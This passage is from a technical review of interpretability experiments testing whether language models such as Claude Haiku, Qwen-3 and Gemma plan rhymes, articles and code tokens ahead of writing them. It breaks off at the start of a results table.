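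In this couplet, the change at the line break also altered the words between the break and the new ending to suit that ending. Hanna and Ameisen later tested this more strictly by measuring whether the altered words make the new ending easier to reach.

The study did not directly test the remaining condition for advance commitment, which is that the ending stays the same when the words between the line break and the ending change. An experimenter could force Haiku to begin the second line with "Nothing on earth could have stopped the", which either "rabbit" or "habit" could follow. If Haiku still chose "rabbit", but chose "habit" when the experimenter suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the ending would depend on the early state and not on one particular wording. The interventions with fixed words come close to this test, but they used only the wording Haiku had chosen itself.

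### The sweep over positions

To find out where the choice takes effect, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one position at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break.

Suppression could work only at the line break, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active nowhere else. The injection is more informative, because the researchers could add "green" at any position. In Haiku, injecting it just before the last word did nothing, even though that position has the shortest route to the output. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, did find the effect there in small open models. Haiku seems to retrieve the planned word from the line break when it produces the end of the line.

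Jacopin distinguishes three claims: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the line break, and features for the planned word are active there before the line begins. The first could also be true of a model that improvises, with the effective position just before the last word, so the case for planning in Haiku depends on the other two.

The sweep used only one poem, and Lindsey and colleagues don't give its steering strength. The strength matters because a hard enough push can put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. In another experiment in the paper, they made Haiku give synonyms instead of antonyms by injecting features at six times their natural strength, and the switch began to work only at about four times. Their suppression can also push the model away from a concept instead of only removing it, as in the paper's introductory example, where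 they set features to a negative multiple of their original value. Setting "rabbit" to zero would be a gentler test of whether Haiku relies on it.

Jacopin also points out that nobody outside Anthropic has checked the result in full, because both Haiku and its transcoder are proprietary. Of the open models Ma and Rui tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break in this way.

### Twenty-five other poems

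Lindsey and colleagues also injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku normally wrote a line ending in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, it wrote that the moon lit "the path of a lone white rabbit".

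Poems about moonlight rarely end their second line with the word "rabbit", so 70% is a large effect even without a measured baseline. But the scoring may have been loose, since one of the lines listed as a success ends in "a timid hare". The injected feature may fix a meaning but leave the exact word open, which would make it closer to a shortlist than to a single planned word.

A larger problem is that the researchers supplied the plan themselves. Neither "green" nor "rabbit" rhymes with "light", so Haiku is unlikely to have chosen either as its rhyme. The experiment shows that Haiku can write towards a word that researchers place at the line break, even when the word spoils the rhyme, but not that Haiku normally places one there itself.

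Planned-word features appeared without any intervention in about half of the poems the researchers examined. They suggest that in the other half, the transcoder may have missed the features, or Haiku may not always plan. The data don't show which explanation is right. If the transcoder missed many plans, half is an underestimate of how often Haiku plans. Even where the features appeared, confirming a plan would require an intervention.

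Suppressing "rabbit" in the carrot couplet is better evidence of normal planning than any case in the 70%, because Haiku had activated that feature by itself. A larger study could suppress such a feature in every poem where one appears, and count how often both the ending and the words before it change. Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The carrot couplet is good evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but doesn't show how often Haiku does so.

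### Planning in later Claude models

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied the couplet again in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A description scores higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original.

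At the line break, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. It also included made-up details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Because of such errors, the researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026).

To test whether the rabbit in the description affected the ending, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each version and steered Opus along the difference between the two, at the line break only. The size of the push was a fraction α of the length of the state being steered. At α = 0.5 and above, no line ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. One line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The researchers put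 the success rate at roughly 50%, and some lines were garbled, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The steering strength is reported for this experiment, but the edit changed more than the rhyme. Replacing the carrot with cheese may have changed the poem's topic for Opus, and a poem about cheese could lead to a mouse without any plan for the last word. The words in between also show little sign of adapting to the new ending. "Like a" stayed in place, since a mouse suits the same comparison as a rabbit.

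The researchers also replaced the whole direction of the state at the line break with the direction rebuilt from the edited description. On Opus 4.6 this changed nothing. On Claude 3.5 Haiku it consistently produced "mouse" when they used the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. A second method, which doesn't use a transcoder, therefore supports the Haiku result. For Opus, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer or be spread over several positions, or that the rebuilt state may be inaccurate.

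Two months later, Anthropic reported in *A global workspace in language models* (2026) that Claude picks its rhyme word ahead of time and that the word can be read from the activations at the start of the line. The accompanying paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, explains the technique. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers estimate how a small change in the model's state affects the chance of the model producing that token, either immediately or later. They average these estimates over a thousand prompts to get one direction per token. A token's direction can be active well before the model writes the token.

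When the researchers swapped the planned rhyme word for another at the start of the line, the whole line changed. The basic swap exchanges the strengths of the two words' directions and leaves the rest of the model's state unchanged. It therefore replaces a plan the model had already formed and uses a strength the model had set, which answers two of the objections to the poem injections.

They also removed the most active of these word directions at every position in the text. Claude still wrote fluently, but its rhyming poetry became worse than that of a much smaller, unmodified model. Multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, so the damage was not specific to rhyme. The removal also covered the position just before the last word, so the rhyming could have worsened because of the change there or the change at the line break.

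## Whether a planned word shapes the words before it

Suppressing "rabbit" in Haiku changed both the end of the line and the words before it. But intervening at the line break could alter those words without making the new ending easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen tested for this in Qwen-3, Alibaba's family of open models. They compared versions with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters (weights), usually written 0.6B to 14B, to see whether planning appears as models grow.

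### Forward and backward planning

Suppose a model has read n tokens and will write the target at position n + k, where k is greater than 1, so at least one other token comes first. The model plans *forward* if an internal representation of the target causes it to write the target at that position. It plans *backward* if the same representation also causes it to write a context that the target fits. Hanna and Ameisen use the term "latent planning" only when a model does both.

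Their example of forward planning alone is a model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". The model may already represent Austin at "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But "is" would follow whatever the capital was called, so even a model that had never learned the name could predict it. The representation of Austin therefore probably doesn't affect the choice of "is".

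A successful probe satisfies neither part of the definition, as Hanna and Ameisen illustrate with a story task adapted from Dong and colleagues. The prompt contains the first sentence of a children's story and an instruction to add a sentence that introduces a new animal. In Llama 3 8B, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted fairly well which of four common animals would appear. The researchers then replaced the activations at that position, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the story switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases. The choice may still have depended on other positions, which they did not patch. But the words before the animal also did little to narrow down which one would follow. One sentence introduced "a small, curious fox", though "small" and "curious" would fit many other animals.

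### Choosing "an" before the noun

English grammar provides a simple test of backward planning, because a writer has to choose between "a" and "an" before writing the noun. *We Found an Neuron in GPT-2* examined this choice in GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model. In the prompt, a narrator picked a pear from a pear tree and then climbed an apple tree, and the prompt ended at the second "picked". The model gave "an" a 64% probability of coming next. When "lemon" replaced "apple", the model preferred "a". Copying the activation of one neuron from the apple run into the lemon run restored half of the difference between the scores for the two articles. That neuron directly raises the score of "an", which explains the last step of the choice but not what activates the neuron. The word "apple" was also already in the prompt.

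Hanna and Ameisen's prompts describe a profession or object and stop before naming it. A typical one reads "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is", and the model should continue with "an accountant". The first sentence shows the format. Of the 458 descriptions, 353 require "a" and 105 require "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored the two groups separately.

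All five models chose the right article for more than 80% of the nouns that take "a". The two smallest never wrote "an". Accuracy on the nouns that take "an" rose through 4B and 8B, but only the 14B model exceeded 80%. When the researchers supplied the correct article, even the small models produced the expected noun fairly often, so failure to find the noun doesn't fully explain their errors. They could produce "accountant" after "an", but the noun had no influence on which article they chose themselves.

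To see how the larger models do this, Hanna and Ameisen traced attribution graphs, much as Lindsey and colleagues had done for Haiku. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is". They activate features that raise the score of "an", which in turn lead to the output. Hanna and Ameisen then used a program to collect the features for the coming noun in every prompt. A feature qualified if it was active at the last position and either it raised the score of the noun (or of the noun's first piece) or the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most strongly.

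The researchers set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. On the "an" prompts, zeroing lowered the probability of the correct article and multiplying raised it sharply, even in the 4B and 8B models. On the "a" prompts, neither had much effect. "A" is much more common than "an", so a model can write it by default without using the noun. The evidence for backward planning therefore comes from the "an" prompts.

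As a baseline, the researchers did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen features that were active at the same position. Zeroing these features occasionally did harm, but multiplying them by five didn't help, so the improvement depended on which features were boosted. Zeroing is still better evidence of how the models normally work, because it only removes something they were using.

The 4B and 8B models seem to have part of the mechanism. They had far fewer active features for the coming noun when they wrongly wrote "a" than when they correctly wrote "an", while the 14B model had many in both cases. The middle-sized models' mistakes therefore come at least partly from not representing the noun strongly enough in time.

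### Could word association explain it?

A simpler explanation doesn't involve planning. The model may have one mechanism that raises the scores of both articles whenever a sentence needs one. The feature for "accountant" might then make "an" score higher than "a" only because the direction it adds to the state resembles the direction for "an".

A feature with strength a and output direction d adds a × d to the state. The network scores "an" by taking the dot product of the final state with a direction u for that token, which measures how far the two point the same way. Leaving aside a final rescaling, multiplying the feature by five therefore changes the score directly by

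4a × (d · u).

The feature can also change the score indirectly, by activating later features that raise "an". To isolate the direct route, Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun features again but held all other features at their original values. The effect became much weaker, whereas simple association alone should have left it almost intact. Zeroing the noun features did less harm, and multiplying them by five now lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Most of the original effect must therefore have passed through later features, which fits the path in the attribution graph.

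That path may itself be a learned link from a noun to its article. Such a link would still be enough for backward planning here, as long as the noun's representation comes first and causes the choice of article. The link seems to work only where the sentence already calls for an article. When the researchers boosted the same noun features in children's stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it.

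Another objection is that the model may store "an accountant" as a single phrase, so that choosing "an" would take no more planning than starting any word of several tokens. Hanna and Ameisen respond by testing sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". The model must do the subtraction before choosing between "is" and "are", and it is much less likely to store "is 1 dog left" as a unit. On 360 such sentences, the two smallest models failed when the answer was "is", the 4B model scored just below chance, and the 8B and 14B models were always right. Zeroing the features for the coming number made "is" less likely, and boosting them made it more likely.

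If a model gives the same answer after the wording before it is changed, that is only weak evidence that it planned the answer. In a further check, the researchers forced the wrong verb into these sentences. The small models still gave the correct number, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog", because they could do the subtraction when they reached the number, whatever verb came before it. The 14B model often changed the number to agree with the verb. That doesn't count against planning either, because the forced verb had made the planned answer ungrammatical.

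The mechanism doesn't extend to every kind of agreement. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, no model got more than 60% of the feminine nouns right. The researchers found few features for the coming noun, and changing them had little effect. The results were better in Chinese, where a number before a noun needs a measure word that depends on the noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". When the researchers replaced one noun's features with another's, the measure word changed to match in 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the strongest. But they tested only ten sentences. About half of the effect also remained when they blocked the indirect routes, so direct association seems to matter more for Chinese measure words than for "an".

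### Planning several tokens ahead in code

In all these cases the target comes immediately after the word it influences. Nainani and colleagues found a longer gap when Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, wrote code to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each. After the name of the list, the model normally writes a comma and then an instruction that ends in the index "1", eight tokens after the comma. When the researchers suppressed early features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and "1" never appeared.

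This suggests the model writes the comma because "1" is coming. But once the bracket closes, the sorting instruction has no place for a "1", so its absence adds little to the evidence from the comma. A stricter test would suppress the early features while keeping the comma and the next few tokens fixed, then check whether the index changed.

The same model showed no planning on the carrot couplet. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last position.

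### Couplets: a new rhyme from almost any line

A model that must end a line with a rhyme has the whole line to prepare for it. Hanna and Ameisen had the 32B version of Qwen-3 write 985 first lines on 43 topics, and the smaller models wrote the second lines. The 14B model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, or about 80% if words that share only a vowel sound count, such as "craze" and "page".

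The attribution graphs suggest that Qwen-3 does most of the work of finding a rhyme late in the process. Given "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14B model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". About halfway through the second line, features that mark the approach of a line ending become active. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, where features for the sound of "stayed" are active, and attention carries that sound forward. When the researchers boosted the line-ending features too early, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens early. Some lines rhymed several times, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

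The sound features at the end of the first line are therefore the most likely place for a plan. The researchers multiplied them by −3 to reverse them, and added the features for another couplet's rhyme there at seven times their usual strength. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a large effect given that even the 14B model normally rhymes only about 60% of the time. This is forward planning, since changing the early representation changes the sound at the end.

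Steering also changed the words before the rhyme in the 8B and 14B models, where steered lines departed from the original wording sooner than lines the researchers had resampled at random. In the two smallest models, steering changed the wording no more than random resampling did.

To test whether the steered line's words suited the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line and had the model fill it in. With steering on, the model completed both lines with the new rhyme about equally often, so the steered words were no better at setting it up. With steering off, the model completed the steered line with the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases.

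Suppose a poet plans to end a line on "night" and writes "The stars came out to fill the winter". Someone who finished the line without knowing the plan would probably still write "night", because the earlier words lead to it. The words in Qwen-3's steered lines did not lead to a particular ending in this way. Once the steering stopped, the model could return to the first line's rhyme and end on a word that fit it instead.

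Without steering, the model continued the original words with the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time. This was expected, because the researchers used only couplets that the model had already rhymed successfully. The 60% rate from the steered words is about what the 14B model achieves on an ordinary line, so the drop does not necessarily mean that those words made the original rhyme somewhat harder to reach.

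The early state thus influences how the line ends, but the words in between show little preparation for that ending. The state also fixes little about the ending. A feature for the sound of "stayed" may be active at "stayed" because that is how the word sounds, and the model may choose the rhyming word much later. A sound also needs less preparation than a word, since many half-finished lines can end in almost any sound. The test therefore can't rule out small adjustments, and the 8B and 14B results did lean slightly towards backward planning. Maar and colleagues, using their own measures, are more positive and report implicit planning in models from 1B upwards.

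### Steering towards a word in ordinary prose

A few of the couplet graphs contained features for a specific rhyming word that were active shortly before the model wrote it. These features often appeared where the word needed other words to lead into it, as "night" does in "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen tested whether such features could make a model prepare for a word in prose. They gave models the openings of sentences from children's stories to continue, and boosted the features to three, five or seven times their usual strength.

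In one story, a girl named Mia "saw a cat and started to follow it". When the researchers boosted the feature for "night", she "saw a cat in the night". Boosting "dream" often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream". The researchers counted a full success only if the text contained the word, stayed coherent, and had changed before the word to suit it. A Claude model judged coherence, agreeing with human labels on 80% of a sample, and the researchers judged by hand whether the context had changed.

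Larger models wrote the word more often and adapted the context more often, but even the 14B model met all three conditions in only 10% of cases. The successes also covered only a few words each, so the objection about stored phrases applies here too. "In the night" and "recurring dream" are familiar combinations, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the features may work by making common phrases that end in the target more likely. The researchers also supplied the target themselves, as with the words injected into Haiku's poems.

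### Computing early for later use

If Qwen-3 hardly uses the rhyme sound until the end of the second line, there must be another reason it is present at the end of the first. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two general possibilities. In *pre-caching*, the network computes information for use at a later position, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. In *breadcrumbs*, the network computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same information happens to be useful at later positions.

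Training could produce either. It adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a penalty that is larger when the model gives the correct next token a lower probability. Since later positions use information from earlier ones, the loss at token 50 also affects what the network learns to compute at token 10. Wu and colleagues blocked this influence with myopic training, in which the computation at each position is trained only on that position's own prediction. If a myopic model does much worse than an ordinary one, pre-caching must matter.

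They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. The network reads random numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, each with a switch z that is 0 or 1. At position n it must output

yₙ = xₙ if zₙ = 0, and sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀) if zₙ = 1.

The sine of the current number doesn't help at the current position, but later positions may need it. A small transformer trained normally learned to compute each sine as the number arrived. With the switch always at 1, its error was 0.0074, while the myopic version's was 1.26, no better than always answering zero.

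The results on ordinary text were very different. A model the size of the smallest GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could read nothing from earlier positions reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text, which is evidence for breadcrumbs. In the Pythia models, though, the gap between ordinary and myopic training widened with size up to 2.8B parameters, so pre-caching may matter more in larger models.

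Later work complicates both findings. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny models on children's stories and found a much larger gap, with a loss of 2.53 for ordinary training and 3.29 for myopic training. They also studied Gemma 2 2B, comparing how much each feature affects the next token with how much it affects later ones. Features that mattered mostly for later tokens contributed less to predictions of tokens up to five places further on. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, but the result is an average over general text and could easily miss a plan that appears only in an occasional rhyme.

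Pre-caching and breadcrumbs both differ from planning. A network that stores a sine for later is pre-caching, but it hasn't chosen any later output. Even myopic training could reward backward planning, because it helps with the next token. For example, a feature for "accountant" makes "an" easier to predict. The sound of "stayed" could also be a breadcrumb, if the network computes it while reading the word.

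Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why models learn so little backward planning. During ordinary training, the model always continues from the correct text. If it wrongly favours "a", it is still given "an" and can go on to predict "accountant". Reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own text and is rewarded for good results, may encourage more planning because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

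## Where open models hold a coming rhyme

Three studies from 2026 tested whether open models plan a couplet's rhyme in advance, and they reached different conclusions. Maar and colleagues found planning in models with as few as a billion parameters. Ma and Rui found that only one of fourteen models relies on the line break for its rhyme. Jacopin found no sign of a plan at the line break in four small models. Their measurements conflict much less than their conclusions. The studies changed activations at different positions and defined a plan differently.

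### Steering at the rhyme word

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They tested nearly all of them both as a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and as a version trained further to follow instructions. For each of ten rhyme families, they had Claude write 105 first lines. They used 85 to compute steering directions and the other 20 to test those directions.

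To steer the model from words that rhyme with "sick" to words that rhyme with "pain", the researchers took the difference between the two sets' average activations and multiplied it by 1.5. They added the result at one position, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and then let the model write the second line.

Steering at the rhyme word worked in every model. The new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering, except in two base models that rhymed poorly anyway. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally ended its line with "where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it ended the line with "bathed in a golden light".

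The words before the rhyme changed too. To check whether those words suited the new ending, the researchers had each model fill in the last word without seeing the first line. For ordinary lines, every model chose words from the original rhyme family more often than from the others. For steered lines, the models chose words from the new family about as often as they had chosen words from the original family for ordinary lines.

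The study's best evidence that a rhyme influences earlier words comes from Gemma2 9B. After a first line ending in "reddish brick", the model favoured "every trick" without steering and "sun and rain" when steered towards "-ain". Someone who saw only "sun and" would probably guess "rain". Hanna and Ameisen found little such preparation in Qwen-3, but they left the first line in place during the fill-in, so its rhyme could still have affected the result.

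The steering direction may encode meaning as well as sound. Lines ending in "-ight" often mention night or light, so the direction could make words about night more likely even if the model has not planned a rhyme. Maar and colleagues reduced this risk by replacing sets of lines in which one final word was too common.

### Changing the cue

Steering can change the rhyme even if the model settled on nothing in advance, because improvising a rhyme also requires information about the word to rhyme with. Suppose a model ignores the rhyme until the end of the second line, then uses the activations at "brick" to produce "trick". If an experimenter makes those activations resemble the ones for "pain", the same model will produce "rain". Writing "pain" in the prompt would have had much the same effect.

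Maar and colleagues argue that changing an early position can predictably change the ending only if that position holds a planning representation. The improvising model is a counterexample, so the steered endings are consistent with both planning and improvisation. The case for planning therefore depends on the words between that position and the ending.

Those words may start to depend on the rhyme only late in the line. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head reads earlier positions with its own weights. Maar and colleagues found two heads in Gemma2 9B that read the first line's rhyme word and the line break throughout the second line. The heads' output usually affects the next word only towards the end of that line. When the researchers set only these two heads' outputs to the values they have under steering, they reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next word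 in four couplets.

A model could therefore write the first half of the line without regard to the rhyme and start preparing for it two or three words before the end. That would be planning, because the coming rhyme would shape the words before it, but the planning would start well after the line break.

Maar and colleagues also steered answers to questions. In all 23 models, steering near the end of the question changed the answer and shifted the choice between "a" and "an" to match it. In a smaller experiment, they asked Gemma3 27B how many keys were left after someone lost 4 of 7, and began its answer with "Now there". Steering at the question mark made the model write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they typed "is" themselves without steering, the model never answered "1", so the number didn't simply follow from the verb.

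That was a favourable example, since steering changed the number in fewer than a tenth of cases overall. The cue problem also remains, because the steering may have changed how the model represented the numbers in the question, and the model could then have worked out both the verb and the answer later.

### Testing the line break

An intervention at the line break is more informative because it leaves the original rhyme word intact. If it changes the ending, the model must be using information about the rhyme that has reached the line break. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

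A weak effect might only mean that the steering was weak. Jacopin found that the lengths of steering directions of this type ranged from 4.0 in a small Llama model to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so multiplying each by 1.5 may not steer every model equally strongly. Activation patching has no strength setting, and Ma and Rui used it on 14 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

They first trained probes to predict the last word of the second line, which came on average eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, a probe looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, a probe at the line break did far better than such guessing, and in the largest model of each family it clearly beat a probe at the first token of the second line. The probe results alone might suggest that all three of these models hold a plan at the line break.

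For the patching, Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". The words in each pair have similar meanings, so the change affects the rhyme more than the subject. They patched the state at one position and layer from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and sampled 20 continuations. One continuation read "and hoped that someone would appear".

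Patching the line break in Gemma-3-27B at layer 33, the best layer, produced the new rhyme in 63% of lines (95% interval: 48% to 78%). The rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rate stayed near zero at every layer.

Patching the rhyme word changed the ending in both of those models at every layer. By the late layers, the line break has already received any information it will get from "fright", yet the ending still follows the patched word. This suggests that both models take the rhyme directly from the rhyme word and make little use of the copy at the line break that the probe can read.

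Replacing the state with zeros, or with the state from a sentence about the weather, almost never produced the new rhyme, so the effect depended on what the patch contained. However, the experiment used only five pairs, and for models other than Gemma-3-27B, the intervals don't rule out an effect of up to about 20% at the line break. The prompts also included the first words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the experiment couldn't show whether the line break influences those words.

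### The handoff in Gemma-3-27B

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word works well in the early layers but loses most of its effect around layer 30, about where patching the line break starts to work. Ma and Rui call this a handoff.

The order of the layers explains the pattern. A patch at "fright" in layer 10 comes before the model copies the sound to the line break, so the model copies the sound of "fear". A patch at "fright" in layer 40 comes too late, because the line break already holds the original sound and later positions read it there. An early patch at the line break has little effect because the model copies the original sound there afterwards.

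To find what does the copying, Ma and Rui ranked attention heads by how strongly they read the rhyme word from the line break. Patching any one head had no measurable effect, and patching the top three together had almost none. Patching the top five produced the new rhyme in 46% of lines.

A head's output can reflect other differences between two runs, so the researchers isolated the route from the rhyme word through the heads in two steps. They first ran the "fright" prompt with only the state at the rhyme word replaced, and recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break. They then reran the original prompt, substituting only those outputs. This produced the new rhyme in 57% of lines, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state.

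Three of the five heads are in layer 28 and two are in layer 30. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did patching the MLPs at the line break. Adding more heads eventually reduced the effect, which fell to 32% with fifteen heads.

Gemma3 27B can rhyme without using the line break. It still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either the rhyme word or the line break, but blocking both badly damaged its rhyming. Blocking tests whether the model can rhyme without the copy that patching shows it mostly uses when intact.

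The fill-in test suggests that the copied sound is more than a cue stored one or two tokens later. In Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, steering at the line break gave results comparable to steering at the rhyme word, so the words in between also led towards the new rhyme. Together with the patching results, this makes Gemma3 27B the best candidate among these open models for committing to a rhyme sound in advance.

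### A rhyme family or a single word

Ma and Rui counted any ending that rhymed with "fear" as a success. A model could therefore pass by settling on only the sound at the line break, then choosing among "near", "appear" and "year" when it reached the end of the next line.

Maar and colleagues tried to distinguish planning for a specific word from planning for a rhyme sound by steering between two words that rhyme, "night" and "light". Claude wrote 20 couplets for each word, and the researchers kept the few first lines after which the model chose the intended word at least 80% of the time. They computed a steering direction from the model's activations at the line breaks and applied it after the line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". The probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B, less than in the experiments with rhyme families.

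The state at the line break may therefore favour one word a little, at least in the larger model. But a first line that strongly suggests "night" is probably also about a different topic from one that suggests "light", which could explain some of the effect. The experiment also tested only one new first line. Neither study gives strong evidence that an open model has settled on a particular word at the line break, as Haiku seems to have done with "rabbit".

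### The position beside the last word

Jacopin tested four base models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six public transcoders in seven combinations. The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the last rhyme. Working on one position at a time, Jacopin suppressed features for the natural rhyme and injected a feature for another word, as Lindsey and colleagues had done in the model Haiku.

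A wider analysis covered 444 combinations of prompt and injected word, and 247 showed a detectable effect. In all 247, the effect was largest at the final position of the prompt, just before the word the model was about to write. The injected word reached a probability of at least 0.1 in only 28 combinations.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) originally presented this peak as a replication of the Haiku result. "Prolepsis" is Jacopin's term for an early commitment that no later layer corrects. A July 2026 revision narrows the claim, reporting that interventions affect the rhyme only at the final token of the prompt, not at the line break. The revision also withdraws a report that rhyme features were active at the final token, because the software had read the activations at the wrong point in the layer.

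One would expect a peak beside the last word with or without a plan. At that position, an injected feature can raise a word's score directly. From an earlier position, its effect has to pass through attention, and much of it may be lost. In the last layer, an injection at an earlier position can't affect that score at all. The sweep may therefore show only where an injection has the most effect.

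Jacopin checked this by injecting random features from the same layer. In 25 of 30 trials, the probability of the word the random feature promoted most also peaked at the final position. But it never rose above 0.3%, whereas with the chosen rhyme features the probability reached 48% in Gemma 2 2B and 85% in Llama 3.2 1B. So the peak's location mostly doesn't depend on the feature, but its size does in these two models.

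The choice of features also limits what the sweep can find. Jacopin selected features whose output direction points towards a particular word. These features are good at producing that word immediately, but a plan at the line break might use different features. The features Jacopin suppressed were not active at the final position, so suppressing them there pushed the model away from the old rhyme without removing anything it was using.

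The apparent conflict between Jacopin's earlier paper and Maar and colleagues may come from where each applied the steering directions. Jacopin applied average differences at the final position in Gemma 2 2B, and this never produced the intended rhyme. Maar and colleagues applied theirs at the end of the first line. A direction that carries only a sound may work there, because later positions can use the sound, but fail at the final position, where it has to pick out a word.

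### Writing the whole last line

Prompts that stop just before the rhyme leave the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin cut the poems at the line break before the last line and had the models write that whole line. The experiment produced 8,640 lines, some without intervention and others with features suppressed, injected or both at that line break.

Steering strongly affected the next word but barely affected the rhyme. With features for "-out" suppressed and "around" injected, Gemma 2 2B began 703 of 720 lines with "around". A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still rhymed with "about" in the line before.

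The number of lines in the new rhyme family rose from 21 without steering to 38 with it, but some of the 38 just repeated "around" at the end. If lines ending in "around" are excluded, the counts are 17 and 23, a difference that could easily be chance. Jacopin also found no redirected rhymes when excluding every line that contained "around", but this is little evidence either way, because only 17 of the 720 steered lines lacked the word.

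Jacopin's final experiment avoided having to choose features. It used pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, and replaced Gemma 2 2B's state at the line break in every layer with the state from the other poem. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. That difference could be due to chance, and the experiment could have detected a rate as low as 1.4%.

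Gemma 2 2B did not rhyme reliably. Without the patch, it produced the poem's own rhyme in 357 of the 1,260 lines, so the patch would not have changed every line even if the model took its rhyme entirely from the line break. In that case, the new rhyme should have appeared in roughly 357 lines and the old rhyme in far fewer than before. Instead, the old rhyme appeared 384 times with the patch.

The line-break states of the two poems did differ, so some information about the rhyme word had reached that position. As in Ma and Rui's Qwen and Llama models, that information had little or no effect on the ending. Jacopin describes the planning site as "not recovered" rather than refuted, because a much larger model such as Haiku may work differently.

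Size alone doesn't explain the results. Patching the line break in Gemma-3 had no effect at 4 or 12 billion parameters and a large effect at 27 billion. But steering at the line break worked in the older Gemma2 9B, and patching failed in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Something in the architecture or training must also matter, but Ma and Rui leave open what it is.

### One model, both strategies

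Nainani and colleagues found planning and improvisation in the same model. In their study, Gemma-2-2B improvised the carrot couplet. They also examined 60 short programming tasks that its instruction-tuned version could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label.

Their definition is stricter than the steering test of Maar and colleagues because it also requires that suppressing an early feature change the next token. This excludes a model that only reads its cue at the end, but it can also miss real plans. A poet who intends to end on "rabbit" might begin the line with "His" whatever the ending, so removing the plan wouldn't change the first word. Part of the disagreement about small models comes from this difference.

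The base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. The researchers had selected tasks that the tuned version solved, so the base version could not do better, but it failed only on planning tasks. In one of these, it had to write a formula for tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. Early features supported both a "2" that belonged in the correct formula and a minus sign that led to a wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between targets more than it creates the ability to plan.

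### Results by position

The patching percentages in the table come from replacing the state at every layer at once, so the figure for the line break in Gemma-3-27B differs slightly from the 63% obtained by patching the best single layer.

| Model | Position changed | Measure | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 open models | Rhyme word, steered | Lines with the new rhyme | Close to the normal rhyming rate in all but two | Maar and colleagues |
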